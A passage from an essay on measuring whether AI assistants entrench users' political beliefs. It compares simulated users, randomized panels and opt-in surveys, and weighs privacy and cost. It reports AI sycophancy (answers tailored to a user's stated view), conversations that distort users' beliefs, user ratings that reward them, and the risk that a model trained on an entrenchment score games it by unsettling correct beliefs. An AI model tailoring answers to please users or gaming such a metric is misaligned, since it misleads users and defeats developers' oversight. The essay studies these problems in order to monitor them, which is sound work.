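With simulated users, a developer can ask the same question many times and change only the view that the user states. This separates a model's political lean from its tendency to agree with users. Suppose 70 per cent of the points in its answers favour rent control when the user supports it, and 40 per cent do when the user opposes it. The average is 55 per cent, so the model leans 5 points from an even split towards rent control. In both cases, the share differs from that average by 15 points in the direction of the user's view, which measures how far the model tailors its answers.

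Simulated users also spare real people from conversations that might distort their views, which is one reason Tarimanishvili used them. But they are much less useful for measuring changes in belief, because if a simulated Marcus reports being 90 per cent sure after a chat, this shows only what one language model produces when it plays someone like Marcus. Anthropic's doubts about its influence test apply here too.

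**Randomized panels.** Of the four methods, only a randomized panel can show whether talking to the assistant caused a change in belief. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, provides a template. A developer could run a similar study before each major release and add questions about certainty and factual knowledge.

Paying 8,000 people $12 an hour for half an hour each would cost $48,000, before platform fees and follow-up surveys. This is far more than an automated index costs, but small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

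Time may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks later. A panel with a one-month follow-up would take nearly half that time. Developers might not need a full panel for every version, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between six models in how they affected people's views. A large change to a model's instructions would be a good reason to run another, because a single added instruction cancelled the assistant's moderating effect in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

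Panel participants are paid to discuss a topic they might never have raised, so panels can measure how a conversation affects beliefs but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

**Opt-in surveys.** A company could also occasionally ask consenting users who raise a contested question how sure they are of their view, then ask again after the chat. If it randomly assigned these users to the old or new model, it could compare how much their certainty changed. This would show whether the new model makes people surer than the old one does, but not how either compares with having no conversation.

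People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and the question may make participants think harder about their view. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the company would be collecting political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The company could reduce the risk by storing only the two ratings and the model version, without the conversation or the person's name.

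That would prevent researchers from following the same person for months, which they would need to do to learn whether entrenchment builds up. The Claude study faced a similar trade-off. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to study the longer trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate.

### From what the assistant writes to what the user believes

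Developers still need panels because transcripts don't reliably show whether users' beliefs have become more entrenched. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the assistant gave more arguments for each user's side, yet users' choices moved closer together. People who used Naveed and Fain's strongly agreeable assistant were no more likely to strengthen their opinions than people who used the default.

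A transcript leaves out much of what determines how a conversation affects a user's beliefs. It does not show what the user already knew, how sure they were at the start, whether they believed the answer or whether they later discussed it with a friend. Most political messages to an assistant express no position, so researchers can't treat people's messages as a survey of their attitudes.

Developers could use a panel to test whether a transcript score is useful. They would randomly assign people to versions of the assistant that differ in how one-sided they are, then check whether the versions with higher scores also make people more certain of their beliefs. If they do, developers could use the score for routine monitoring and run panels less often. If certainty rises by the same amount with every version, say 2 points, the score is not measuring anything that matters for entrenchment.

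This check has to compare versions of the assistant rather than individual conversations, because users who are already committed to a belief may ask more leading questions and may also become surer of it whatever the assistant writes.

### How much AI use is political?

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, taken from three public collections. Political content appeared in 3.9 per cent of them. The share was 3.3 per cent in WildChat, 3.9 per cent on a site where people compare models, and 18.7 per cent among conversations that users chose to share publicly. None of these collections is a representative sample of AI users.

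Zu defines politics broadly enough to include requests for help with a government form. Of the political messages, 64.7 per cent asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4 per cent expressed an opinion or made an argument. The rest mostly involved drafting or processing text.

To estimate the scale, Sharma, McCain and colleagues assume that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. If 3.9 per cent were political, there would be 3.9 million political conversations a day. If 9.4 per cent of those involved opinion or argument, there would be about 370,000 of that kind. This last figure is very rough because it applies a share of messages to conversations.

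The lower figure probably misses some conversations that could entrench people, such as Marcus's questions about how rent control helps older tenants, which would count as seeking information. The higher figure includes many conversations that could not entrench anyone, such as requests to translate an official letter.

A developer that tracked only political conversations would also miss personal quarrels, where agreement seems to have some of its largest effects. In the Claude study, moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8 per cent.

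The timing of measurements matters too. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the United States became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme. A survey in a quiet month could therefore be misleading about an election season.

### Reasons to track it

The most obvious reason to track entrenchment is scale. Even the severe form of reality distortion potential, at 0.076 per cent, would affect 76,000 conversations a day, again assuming a daily total of 100 million. Scale multiplies benefits too, so ordinary assistants would look very good for society if they correct more false beliefs than they entrench. Either possibility is a reason to measure, because even a small average effect would matter, and nobody yet knows whether these conversations make people more or less certain of their political views.

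Developers are also the only ones who know how people use their products over months, which instructions the assistant received, and how an unreleased model behaves. Outside researchers can still do much of the work, and they have run most of the randomized experiments on entrenchment. But they usually have to wait until a model is public, and they can rarely follow its ordinary users over time.

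A company that measures its own product has an incentive to choose a measure that makes the product look good. Publishing the method helps. Sharma, McCain and colleagues released their grading instructions so that other companies could apply them. Independent researchers could also run the panels, and the company could give them early access to the model.

Another reason to track entrenchment is that the user ratings companies already collect may not reveal it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice. But people who appeared to have adopted a false belief rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

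This does not prove that people reward agreement, because the conversations may have differed in other ways. Training on approval also doesn't always make matters worse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a model trained to predict preferences to pick the best. This did not greatly change the share of disempowering answers.

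Companies don't necessarily have to choose between balance and popularity. In the study by Stray and colleagues, approval of balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower than approval of answers written entirely from the reader's side. Approval ratings may not push models strongly towards entrenching users' beliefs, but they can't show whether entrenchment is happening.

### Objections

One objection is that the effects found so far are small and inconsistent, so the money would be better spent on more serious risks. This is a good argument against an elaborate permanent programme, but a weaker one against adding a few questions about certainty to studies that companies already run, especially since so many existing experiments never measured certainty. The effects may also be larger than average among people who return to the same grievance or theory every day.

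Privacy is a stronger objection to some methods than to others. Reading people's conversations to see whether their political views are hardening would be intrusive even if only software did the reading, and a government might demand the results. Panels avoid this problem because participants volunteer and know that researchers will study their answers. A developer could learn a lot from panels and simulated users before collecting any new data about its customers.

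AI companies also can't calculate how confident people should be in their views on, say, rent control, and many people would not want them to try. But they can compare two versions of a model without knowing this. If people are surer of their original view after using the new version than after using the old one, but answer no more factual questions correctly, the extra certainty is suspicious whichever side they are on. This comparison works less well for questions of value, where people can become surer for good reasons that no factual test would detect.

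Deliberative polls offer another standard, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits too. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the results go out of date. The researchers left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

The most serious objection is that a measure of entrenchment could become a training target. The easiest way to stop people becoming too sure is to make them doubt everything. Suppose a group is 90 per cent sure of its answers and right 90 per cent of the time. An assistant that lowered the group's confidence to 70 per cent without changing any answers would score well on a measure that rewards falling certainty, but the group's Brier score, where lower is better, would worsen from 0.09 to 0.13. A model trained on such a measure might unsettle people who are right about vaccine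 safety as readily as people who are wrong about it.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against using DeliberationBench as a training target. A model could move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by different means, so a good score would not show that the model had given people good reasons. Some models might also inform people better than a poll does, and training would then penalize them.

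Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the results out of training and always reporting certainty alongside accuracy. Some risk remains, because a company that repeatedly picks whichever version scores best is still optimizing for the score, only more slowly. The company could also change the questions for each panel and, when a result is unusual, read the conversations of the volunteers who produced it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large departures from their benchmark one at a time, and are especially concerned about those that would benefit the company that made the model.
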